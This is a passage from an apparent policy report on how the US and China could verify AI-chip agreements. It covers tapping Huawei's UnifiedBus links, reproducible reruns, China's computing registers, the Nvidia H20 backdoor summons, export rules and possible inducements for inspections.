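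Inspectors would therefore have to tap UnifiedBus, Huawei's technology for linking chips inside a system. It helps that UnifiedBus uses optical fibre between racks, because inspectors could split the fibre. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's current 384-chip system fills 16 racks, which implies a couple of dozen chips per rack, with the computing power of roughly 20 H100s. Any larger job has to use the links between racks. Nvidia, by contrast, joins 72 chips in one rack with copper. If they are Blackwells, about 180 H100-equivalents can work together without using fibre.

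It is unclear whether UnifiedBus links have enough light to spare for a tap. Cankaya calculates that single-mode fibre, the type used for longer links, can usually lose 5% or 10% of its light to a tap. Multimode fibre, a cheaper type used for short links, generally cannot if the cabling is standard. Even a small loss would make links fail more often, and one brief failure can interrupt a training job. Engineers would have to measure the effect of a tap on a real Huawei system.

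Encryption could be a bigger obstacle. Cankaya describes encrypted links between AI chips as mainly an Nvidia trend, but Huawei plans them too, under the name Unisec. If the keys stay inside the chips' protected areas, even the operator cannot decrypt the recorded traffic. An agreement would have to require Huawei to leave the tapped links unencrypted or provide another way to recover the data.

### Getting the same answer twice

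Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips do trillions of such sums, and they may add the numbers in a different order when the software or the number of chips changes.

This is manageable if inspectors can copy the original conditions. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* reports tests of finished models in dozens of setups. In nearly all of them, repeating a run under the same settings gave exactly the same bits, and the differences between setups were consistent instead of random. Training is harder to repeat, but Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic systems.

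For Ascend, the company would have to record the version of CANN (Huawei's software for the chips), the random seeds, the grouping of the data and how it divided the work among chips. The inspectors' 683 chips would have to add the numbers in the same order as the original 16,384, or the inspectors would have to accept an approximate match. The many variants of the Ascend 950 could make matching harder, because chips with different numbers of working cores may divide a calculation differently.

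### The inspectors' own Ascends

Inspectors need the same kind of chip to rerun a computation exactly, so they still have to trust the chip to some extent, which off-chip verification is meant to avoid. Huawei could build a hidden function into its chips that recognises a rerun and returns the expected answer. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing their chips at random from ordinary deliveries, keeping them off outside networks and using their own processors to control them.

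They could also ask the company to convert its code for Nvidia chips and check that the results roughly agree. Simulating an Ascend precisely on trusted chips would avoid the problem, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, simulating one second of the example run would occupy 683 similar chips for nearly three days.

US export controls could hinder inspections by both countries. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate these controls, so American inspectors might need an exemption. Chinese inspectors would need Nvidia's best chips to rerun American training, but the US keeps those chips out of China. A jointly verified data centre in a third country could hold both Ascend and Nvidia chips.

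### Prototypes

The parts are further developed than the whole system. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record every trade, and researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. But Cankaya and colleagues have tested their gateway only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. They expect that a small team would need a few months to build a physical demonstration. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and recommend pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the equipment.

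It is unclear whether anyone has tried these methods on Chinese accelerators. The classifier that reached 98.2% accuracy was for Nvidia chips, and an Ascend may have a different power pattern. Cankaya and colleagues say a basic demonstration needs only one AI server, one gateway and one server for the checks. Using an Ascend as the AI server would show whether inspectors can reproduce the server's answers exactly, but testing taps on UnifiedBus would take at least two racks.

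## How the Chinese state traces and controls AI chips at home

China's government keeps a register of large computing centres and has asked operators how many chips they hold and what share are Chinese. It also influences which chips companies buy. Its known measures track sites, pools of computing power or transactions, and none is known to follow individual chips or use functions built into them.

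| Measure | What officials track | Who runs it | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of computing centres | Sites above 100 standard racks | Industry ministry, through local authorities | Operators' declarations |
| 2025 computing survey | Sites, including total chips and the domestic share | Three central bodies, through local authorities | Operators' declarations |
| Computing-power identifiers | Pools of public computing power | Industry ministry and provincial regulators | Registration and network software |
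| Automated monitoring | Computing resources in each province and at major firms | Industry ministry | Automatic data collection, from unclear sources |
| National supercomputing internet | Whole centres | A consortium | Scheduling software |
| Guidance on buying chips | Companies' purchases | Various authorities | Notices and import approvals |
| Draft technology export rules | Transfers of technology abroad | Commerce and science ministries | Registration and licences |

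### Counting sites and chips

The register belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In January 2025 Shanghai's industry commission passed on the ministry's order to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts of equipment, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts.

The register's threshold of 250 kilowatts is low enough to be useful. A site of that size can run about 250 H100s or, at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, Ascend chips with the combined computing power of about 90 H100s. Even 250 H100s could complete only about 7 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, which is below the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. Satellites struggle to find data centres below about 10 megawatts, 40 times the register's threshold.

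A second survey, in spring 2025, covered the chips themselves. The state planning commission, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration ordered it nationwide. Shanghai's version, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), applied to existing, unfinished and planned facilities as of midnight on 31 March. Operators had to report their number of chips, the domestic share, their computing capacity and how full their racks were, then submit two stamped paper copies and a USB stick. The Shanghai commission held them responsible for accuracy, allowed almost no later changes and forbade them to leak the data.

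These are totals for a facility, and the survey covered ordinary computing as well as AI. If an operator sold 500 Ascends and bought 500 others, its total would stay the same.

### Identifiers for computing power

In May 2025 the ministry issued *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan to interconnect computing power so that customers in one province can use spare capacity in another. Each resource receives a standard identifier (算力标识) that encodes its owner, sector, location, type and specification. The ministry wanted the standards and identifiers largely in place by 2026, and public computing power connected nationwide by 2028.

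"Resource" here covers AI clusters and supercomputers, but also virtual machines and APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. A supplier can replace every chip behind an API without changing the API, so the identifier works more like an internet address than a serial number. Researchers at a state academy have designed it that way. *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计* (刘, 张 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for describing and locating resources, and *基于算力标识符的类DNS解析机制研究* (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026) adds a three-level lookup system modelled on the internet's domain names.

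*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the construction plan for the network's nodes, sets out how a supplier joins. The supplier registers with a service centre, receives a unique identifier and files a record with the national node. Gateway software then sends live information about the supplier's resources, work scheduling and the applications in use. Companies run the trading and scheduling, and provincial communications administrations manage the identifiers and monitoring.

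Officials could learn a lot from this about how busy a cluster is. But the action plan covers "public" computing power, which seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, so a developer training models on its own cluster may never need an identifier. Shanghai invites suppliers to apply to join its platform, and those that join promise to report the type and scale of their computing power, according to a 2026 notice from the city's data bureau.

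In January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring across all 31 provincial-level regions and at major computing companies by the end of the year, according to 环球网 (2026), a Chinese news site. It is unclear whether the readings come from chips, servers or data-centre management software. The readings should be more current than a survey, but an operator that controls the reporting software could still falsify them.

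The identifiers are part of a wider project, the national integrated computing network. Another part, the national supercomputing internet, connects whole centres and schedules work among them. When 环球网 reported on it, it had connected more than 30 major centres and raised their utilisation by an average of 40%.

### Steering construction and purchases

Officials also influence where companies build. In August 2025, Vice-Minister Xiong Jijun said the industry ministry would steer local governments on where to put AI facilities, according to SMM's *MIIT to Steer Orderly Expansion of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2025). Energy policy also applies to whole sites. According to 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, 306 of China's computing facilities have official "green" status, and the country's computing facilities together used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6% of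 national consumption.

The rules on buying chips are less public. In summer 2025, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using Nvidia's H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That November, Reuters reported a stricter order requiring state-funded data centre projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

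Such orders push buyers towards Huawei but don't trace its chips. An official checking whether a facility had complied could start with the share of domestic chips it reports, which is one of the figures in the 2025 survey.

### The Nvidia summons

Beijing made its clearest objection to control through chips on 21 July 2025, when the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and operate those backdoors remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use "controllable" domestic chips. Two days later, the Trump administration told officials in its AI Action Plan to explore location checks on advanced chips.

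On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and ordered it to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It cited no test of an H20.

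A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and any fine that followed would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. A formal cybersecurity review was a bigger threat. The American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It then published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post argued that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. But Nvidia accepted optional monitoring software that customers knew about and controlled,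 which leaves room for voluntary location checks.

The notices against the H20 followed within weeks, so Beijing achieved part of what a failed review would have done. In 2026 it reportedly tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips, and Nvidia's market share in China fell sharply. In November the Israeli news site ynet covered Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia had privately admitted it could track its chips, and presented this as contradicting the company's public position. The account makes the regulator's worry about tracking look more reasonable, but it does not contradict Nvidia's denial of kill switches, since locating a chip is different from disabling it.

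The episode is good evidence that Beijing objects to foreign control of chips in China, but weak evidence that it objects to control in general. The industry ministry had published its plan to monitor computing power only two months earlier, and the security ministry proposed countering foreign backdoors with chips that China could control. Beijing may also have had a commercial motive. American officials had said that selling the H20 would slow Huawei's growth in China, and Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the chip rose sharply afterwards. If the aim was mainly to protect Huawei, the summons is weaker evidence of Beijing's views on tracking technology.

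### Rules on exporting chips

China's newest export proposals cover the knowledge needed to design AI chips more clearly than the chips themselves. In October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The list includes design technologies for some AI processors and memory chips, according to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also includes chip design among the targets.

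Public comment closed on 15 November, but the registration requirement has applied since the announcement. Companies must register a transfer before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign party take control of its owner. They must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price on the form.

The ministries explicitly extended the controls on solar technology to key equipment that embodies it, but the announcement contains no such clause for AI. A company might therefore need permission to license an accelerator design to a Russian firm, but under this catalogue it probably would not need permission to sell that firm 10,000 finished Ascends. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of the 2025 catalogue that China also has two export control lists for dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses).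 Beijing could add finished accelerators to one of those lists.

For now, the commerce ministry seems keen to let Chinese computing expand abroad. According to Xinhua, Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas, or have chips made in foreign fabs, would get automatic licences almost at once. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. The provincial surveys would not cover an Ascend chip in a Huawei data centre in the Gulf, so the state could have a worse record of it than of one in Shanghai.

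### Why Beijing might trace its own chips

Scarcity gives the government an immediate reason to keep better records, so that chips don't sit idle. Tencent raised its capital spending by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it could not buy enough GPUs, according to the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2026). The industry ministry's explanation of its action plan, in 中国电子报 (2025), is mostly about matching supply with demand. But officials can do that if they know which clusters have spare capacity, without identifying each chip.

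Resale is a better reason for tracing individual chips. Ascend prices are rising, so a company that got chips cheaply through a subsidised project could sell them at a profit, perhaps abroad. It could hide the sale by reporting the same number of chips as before. If officials had each chip's public key, they could request a signed reply from a specific chip, using the identity hardware that Huawei says Ascend chips already have.

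China already traces other products individually. A national platform guided by the industry ministry gives humanoid robots identity codes and tracks them from factory to recycling, according to a May 2026 report in 中国电子报. The state's identifier system for industry is far larger. *工业互联网标识解析体系“贯通”行动计划（2024-2026年）* sets a target of 600 billion registrations by 2026 and 50 million "active carriers", which are hardware parts that can transmit their own identifiers. By comparison, Huawei may make 1.5 million AI chips this year, so cost is a weak argument against a chip register, though a stronger one against adding circuits to every chip.

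Officials may also want to supervise AI developers. The commerce ministry justified its export proposals partly by the need to keep AI under human control. A list of large clusters would show officials who could train a powerful model, but to supervise the training, they would also need to know what the chips were doing.

Beijing's best reason to avoid tracing chips through hardware is that doing so could recreate the weakness it complained about in Nvidia's H20. If a Chinese regulator could disable Huawei's Ascend chips remotely, so could an American agency that stole the regulator's keys. Hardware that only reports to the regulator is safer, but an adversary would still value a live map of China's AI clusters.

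Tracking by Beijing could also put off the foreign customers Huawei hopes to win from Nvidia, since a buyer who dislikes American monitoring may not want Chinese monitoring either. This matters little to Huawei while it cannot meet demand at home, but it would matter more once supply catches up.

Some companies would have their own reasons to resist a register with the model and serial number of every chip. It would document purchases of banned chips, and a leak would help American prosecutors find the suppliers. In October 2026, for example, banned Nvidia B300s turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Owners of smuggled chips might file false returns, and some officials might prefer not to have a record.

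Monitoring chips by site and pool seems to meet most of Beijing's needs at little risk. If Beijing does begin tracing individual Ascend chips, it would most likely start with subsidised chips and chips sold abroad, where resale is the main worry.

### A base for outside verification

The Chinese records could give inspectors a first list of where to look. The March 2025 survey could be particularly useful because officials conducted it for domestic purposes, before any agreement on chips. Operators had little reason then to hide Ascends from future American inspectors, though they may have had good reason to hide smuggled Nvidia chips. However, the survey predates most of the roughly 800,000 chips that Huawei made in 2025 and all of its 2026 output.

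Totals also don't show where missing chips are. If Huawei's records showed that it sold 1.5 million chips but operators reported only 1.4 million, the other 100,000 could be in warehouses, abroad, at sites too small to register or in a secret cluster. On Epoch AI's average for 2026, they would equal about 59,000 H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

Adding each chip's public key to the site register would make it much easier to identify missing chips. Huawei would record the keys at the packaging plant, and each data centre would list the ones it held. If 100,000 chips went missing, inspectors would know which ones and who had bought them. The industry ministry plans to write or revise more than 50 computing standards by 2027, according to Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025), and one of them could set the format for these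 lists.

Inspectors would still need access, but Beijing treats the survey data as confidential, and its export rules could be another obstacle. The commerce ministry applies those rules when restricted technology moves from China to another country, so sending an Ascend layout to a foreign laboratory might require a licence. The automatic licences for work on international standards might cover engineers who write a joint specification. They would not obviously cover inspectors who examine the circuits, though the ministry could write an exception for them.

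The records probably also omit military and intelligence clusters, the sites that would worry Washington most. Shanghai addressed its 2025 survey to telecoms, computing-infrastructure and cloud companies, so it presumably left those clusters out. National electricity figures would not reveal one either, because a 10-megawatt site would use about 0.05% as much power as all of China's computing facilities did in 2025.

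The registers could work well for catching a private company that resells chips or understates its holdings, because the company does not control the state's copy. They are a much weaker check on the state itself, since the ministry that keeps the list could remove a site from it. Inspectors could check the chip totals through random visits to registered sites, but they would also have to visit unregistered buildings to find out whether the list was complete.

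## What could lead China to agree

Easing export controls on memory is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in exchange for checks on its chips. China has asked for this, and Huawei can't make many more chips without it. American AI chips would be a weaker offer, because Beijing has repeatedly limited Chinese companies' purchases of them. The two governments are now holding talks on AI, but none of the commitments they have announced involves inspecting chips.

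| Offer | What China would gain | What the United States would give up | If China cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips sold to China | More compute at once | Part of its lead | It can stop new sales but not recall chips |
| American chips rented abroad | Compute without import approvals | Part of its lead | Cloud companies can cut off access quickly |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | More finished Ascends | Its tightest limit on Huawei | It can stop new shipments |
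| Chipmaking machines | Lasting production capacity | Much of its long-term lead | The machines keep running, though it can withhold parts and servicing |
| Equal inspection | A view of far more chips than it reveals | Secrecy in its own data centres | It can expel the inspectors, who keep what they learned |
| Assurance for foreign buyers of Ascend | An export market | A way to slow Huawei | It can threaten buyers again |
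| A role in writing standards | Features it can check for itself | Sole control of the design | Published standards stay published |
| Lower risk from AI | Limits on American labs | The freedom of those labs | It can drop its own limits |

### American chips sold to China

Washington has twice reopened the Chinese market to an Nvidia chip, and both times Beijing held its own companies back.

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute. In July the administration agreed to allow sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia and officials were discouraging companies from buying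 the H20.

The H200 followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Tang and Tran, shipments to China could not exceed half of shipments to American customers, and the chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory so that Washington could charge a 25% tariff. Beijing approved imports selectively.

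An American official said that deliveries had started by mid-July but were very limited. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

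At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s. That is a small part of the nearly one million that the licensing policy could have allowed, but those chips would provide more than a third as much computing power as Huawei produces in an average quarter of 2026. Chinese companies clearly still wanted H200s, and their government seems to have treated the chips as what Tang and Tran call a "temporary bridge", useful until domestic production grows.

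Bessent's account may also overstate Chinese reluctance. The tariff and the reporting conditions made the H200 less attractive, and Nvidia's new management is more cautious about China, according to Caixin. Still, Beijing turned away the H20 when Chinese companies were short of chips, which is hard to explain if it highly valued access to Nvidia's chips. An offer of more H200s would probably not persuade Beijing to allow inspections of Huawei.

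### American chips rented abroad

The latest American rule restricts remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies use much more. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing this service have 90 days to get a licence or risk restrictions on future exports.

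The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips could complete a 90-day training run of about 2 × 10^24 operations, far less than a leading model requires. The rule also counts chips in linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips across several connected sites.

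ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than all the Chinese-designed chips in use. Renting doesn't require Beijing's import approval, so it is better evidence than H200 sales of what the companies want. Licences for rented chips could therefore be an inducement. They would also be easy to withdraw, because cloud providers already measure usage for billing and, as Tang and Tran note, can revoke access in real time.

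Beijing would see the same feature as a reason not to concede much. It would be recovering something its companies had until November, and Washington could take it away again overnight. American politics adds to the uncertainty. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang, which Chinese negotiators could hardly have planned for.

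### Memory and chipmaking machines

In 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to loosen its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An Ascend 950DT uses four stacks of HBM, so a million stacks would yield 200,000 chips if a fifth of packages failed. Those chips would equal about 100,000 H100s. China would gain much more from making them than from importing 100,000 H100s, because it would also build up its own chip industry.

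The United States would give up its most effective limit on Huawei, and South Korea would probably have to cooperate, since Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory. If Huawei hid the chips it made with this memory, every million stacks could support a secret 90-day run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

Supplying the memory in small lots would reduce that risk. Each quarter's shipment could depend on the previous quarter's stacks being accounted for in registered chips. Inspectors could check the count against the foreign makers' records, which Beijing could not alter, and China would lose the next shipment if the numbers did not match. This wouldn't catch chips made with smuggled, Chinese or slower memory.

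Lithography machines are a much worse thing to trade because they work for many years, and their owner can keep using them after an agreement collapses. China also did not ask for them in the 2025 talks, so the United States would be offering its least reversible concession without knowing whether China would give anything in return.

### Equal inspection of American data centres

China would learn much more from equal inspection than it would reveal, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Inspectors could tell Beijing whether American labs were keeping to a limit.

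Whether the United States would agree is at least as doubtful as whether China would. American data centres belong to private companies, hold some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and sometimes do government work. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter them, which Congress would probably have to grant.

The American record on arms control is mixed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in Utah for 13 years, while Americans did the same at a plant in Votkinsk. But in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, partly to protect company secrets and its own biodefence work. China has continued to call for a binding inspection system.

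Washington might accept inspections but limit them, as it has done with chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites international inspectors' power under the Chemical Weapons Convention to carry out "challenge inspections" when one state suspects another of a violation. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. If Washington insisted on similar exceptions for data centres, Beijing would want them for Huawei.

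Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments start by requiring large computing providers to report the locations of their AI data centres to domestic regulators. China already does something similar. The United States required companies to report large computing clusters under a 2023 executive order, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, so even this first step would require a change in American policy.

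### Assurance for foreign buyers of Ascend

In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. Its first announcement covered use "anywhere in the world", but officials later removed those words. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

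The warning put foreign buyers in a difficult position. Days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend servers, and the ministry withdrew the statement almost at once.

An agreement could protect buyers of Chinese chips from American penalties if the chips were on a shared register and passed location checks. Huawei would get a legal export market, and Washington would get a record of where the chips went, including any that ended up in Russia. China's strong response to the guidance suggests that Beijing cares about the threat of penalties. But protecting foreign buyers would do little for Huawei until it can meet demand at home.

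Washington could withdraw the assurance if China cheated, but customers in countries such as Malaysia that had followed the rules would suffer first. That makes the threat less believable, particularly for chips already running in hospitals or government offices. It would be more believable if it covered only new purchases.

### A role in writing the standards

If Chinese engineers helped write the requirements, they could specify Chinese encryption algorithms and keep out features that Beijing considers dangerous. One such feature might be remote shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty whose verification methods would let an international council disable chips remotely if it could not confirm that their owners were complying. China objected to the mere possibility that the H20 chip could be disabled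 this way.

The offer requires the United States to give up little except sole control of the design. It also suits China's diplomacy, since Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. But a say in the design would hardly be enough on its own to persuade Beijing to open a data centre to inspection.

### Lower risk from AI itself

If Chinese leaders believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, they would value an agreement that restrains American labs even if it gave China no chips or memory. This inducement is also partly self-enforcing, because American labs could resume their work if China cheated, although a well-hidden violation could still give China a head start.

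Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI race suggests that China might need less persuading than the United States. If winning is worth 1.5, an equal agreement is worth 1, and the United States has an 80% chance of winning, then racing is worth 1.2 to the United States and 0.3 to China, ignoring the risk of catastrophe. China should therefore accept an agreement even if it is worth only a third as much to China as an equal one, while the United States should accept an equal agreement only if it sees a substantial risk of catastrophe.

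Chinese leaders may not accept those odds, since China's best AI models are only months behind American ones. They may also doubt that the United States would keep its side of the agreement, which would make it less valuable to them. But the model is a good reason not to assume that only China would need an inducement.

### Whether a cap would preserve the American lead

A freeze on the number of chips would leave the United States far ahead, and China has long rejected that kind of arrangement for nuclear weapons. It refuses to join American and Russian arms reductions until those countries cut their much larger arsenals. Unequal limits can also break down after countries agree to them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice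 that it would leave.

Negotiators could set the same limit on each training run for the United States and China. Because American labs are ahead, they would reach that limit long before most Chinese labs did. A 90-day run of 10^27 operations takes 42% of the computing power Huawei makes in 2026, but less than 2% of what Nvidia makes.

Under an equal limit per run, however, the United States could still carry out many more runs and experiments and serve many more users. Equal totals of chips would remove that advantage but are much harder to imagine, because American companies would have to switch off most of the chips they own to match China. Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, and Nvidia makes roughly eight times that many in a year. An equal limit per run therefore seems the fairest rule that Washington might accept.

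### What inspectors would learn

The foreign machines in SMIC's fabs may be the most sensitive thing an inspector would see. If buyers diverted some of them from their stated destinations, serial numbers and delivery labels could lead American officials to the suppliers. China therefore risks opening its factories, losing its suppliers and ending up with fewer chips than if it had refused inspections.

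Chinese negotiators would find it hard to believe a promise not to use the information. They would remember that in the 1990s American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as American officials acknowledged in 1999.

Starting outside the factories would be easier. The two states could exchange lists of large data centres, then let inspectors visit a few and count the chips, which would not reveal how SMIC made them. The draft treaty also allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. But a secret production line might go unnoticed for years. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave sovereignty and commercial frictions out of their assessment of chip tracking, though these are the frictions most likely to decide how much of their system China would accept.

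### Whether either side would keep the bargain

China has good reason to doubt American promises on chips. Within 20 months, Washington restricted the H20, allowed it again, allowed the H200 and then restricted rented chips. Chatham House calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and notes that Congress was trying to tighten controls while the president loosened them. A later president could also reverse an agreement that Congress had not approved.

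Americans have their own grievances. China bought far less from the United States than it promised in the 2020 trade deal, and American officials accused it of breaking a 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

Yet the two governments have made at least one deal that did not depend on trust. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and in October Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side agreed to suspend its measures, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains. The American suspension was to last until 9 November 2026 unless Washington extended it. Either government could have restored its controls within days.

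A chip agreement could use the same method. The states might begin by reporting their large data centres in return for something small and reversible, such as licences for a fixed amount of rented compute. If the reports proved accurate, they could add visits and then shipments of memory. Each stage would be short enough that no state would lose much if another broke its promise.

China can take back a trade concession more easily than it can take back information. It can stop exporting rare earths again, but once it has told American officials where a data centre is, it can't undo the disclosure. The first reports should therefore cover commercial sites that are already visible in satellite images, such as Horinger.

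### How growing output would change China's terms

As China's own chip output grew, it would want more American chips in return for agreeing. If it could make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), easing export controls on HBM would be worth nothing to it, and American chips would be worth less each year. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China is unlikely to make enough HBM before 2028, but in the optimistic case for Chinese production in 2030, the United States would have little hardware left to offer.

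Other parts of China's position could soften. Huawei would have chips to sell abroad and would want foreign buyers to feel safe using them. An equal limit would no longer look like a way to keep China behind. Washington would have more to fear from Ascend chips that nobody was checking, so it might offer China more.

By the race model's rough estimate, if China's chance of winning rose from 20% to 50%, the value of racing would rise from 0.3 to 0.75 for China and fall from 1.2 to 0.75 for the United States. China would then demand a better agreement, and the United States would prefer an equal agreement to racing even if it saw no risk of catastrophe. The inducements that depend on scarcity work best in the next two years or so, but the political conditions for an equal agreement may be better later, when there will be many more chips to count.

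### Where the talks stand

The United States and China agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called this round of talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

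Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced a formal dialogue and an agreement to set up the warning channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which describe an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. The texts are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

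*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. This is the closest item to verification on the official agenda, and it concerns how each country tests its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

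Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented chips took effect. The US Treasury, which leads the American side of the talks, helped write that rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent said after the meeting that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained.

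Xi's and Trump's public positions differ more than their joint statements suggest. Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position requires little of China unless other countries ask to inspect its chips. Trump's position leaves room for a bilateral deal but would be hard to reconcile with allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

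Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than either government. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in calling for ways to verify safety claims made by AI developers and potentially by other states. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the same group called for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. These scientists have some influence in Beijing, but their support for verification in principle does not settle who could enter SMIC's factories or hold the keys to Ascend chips.

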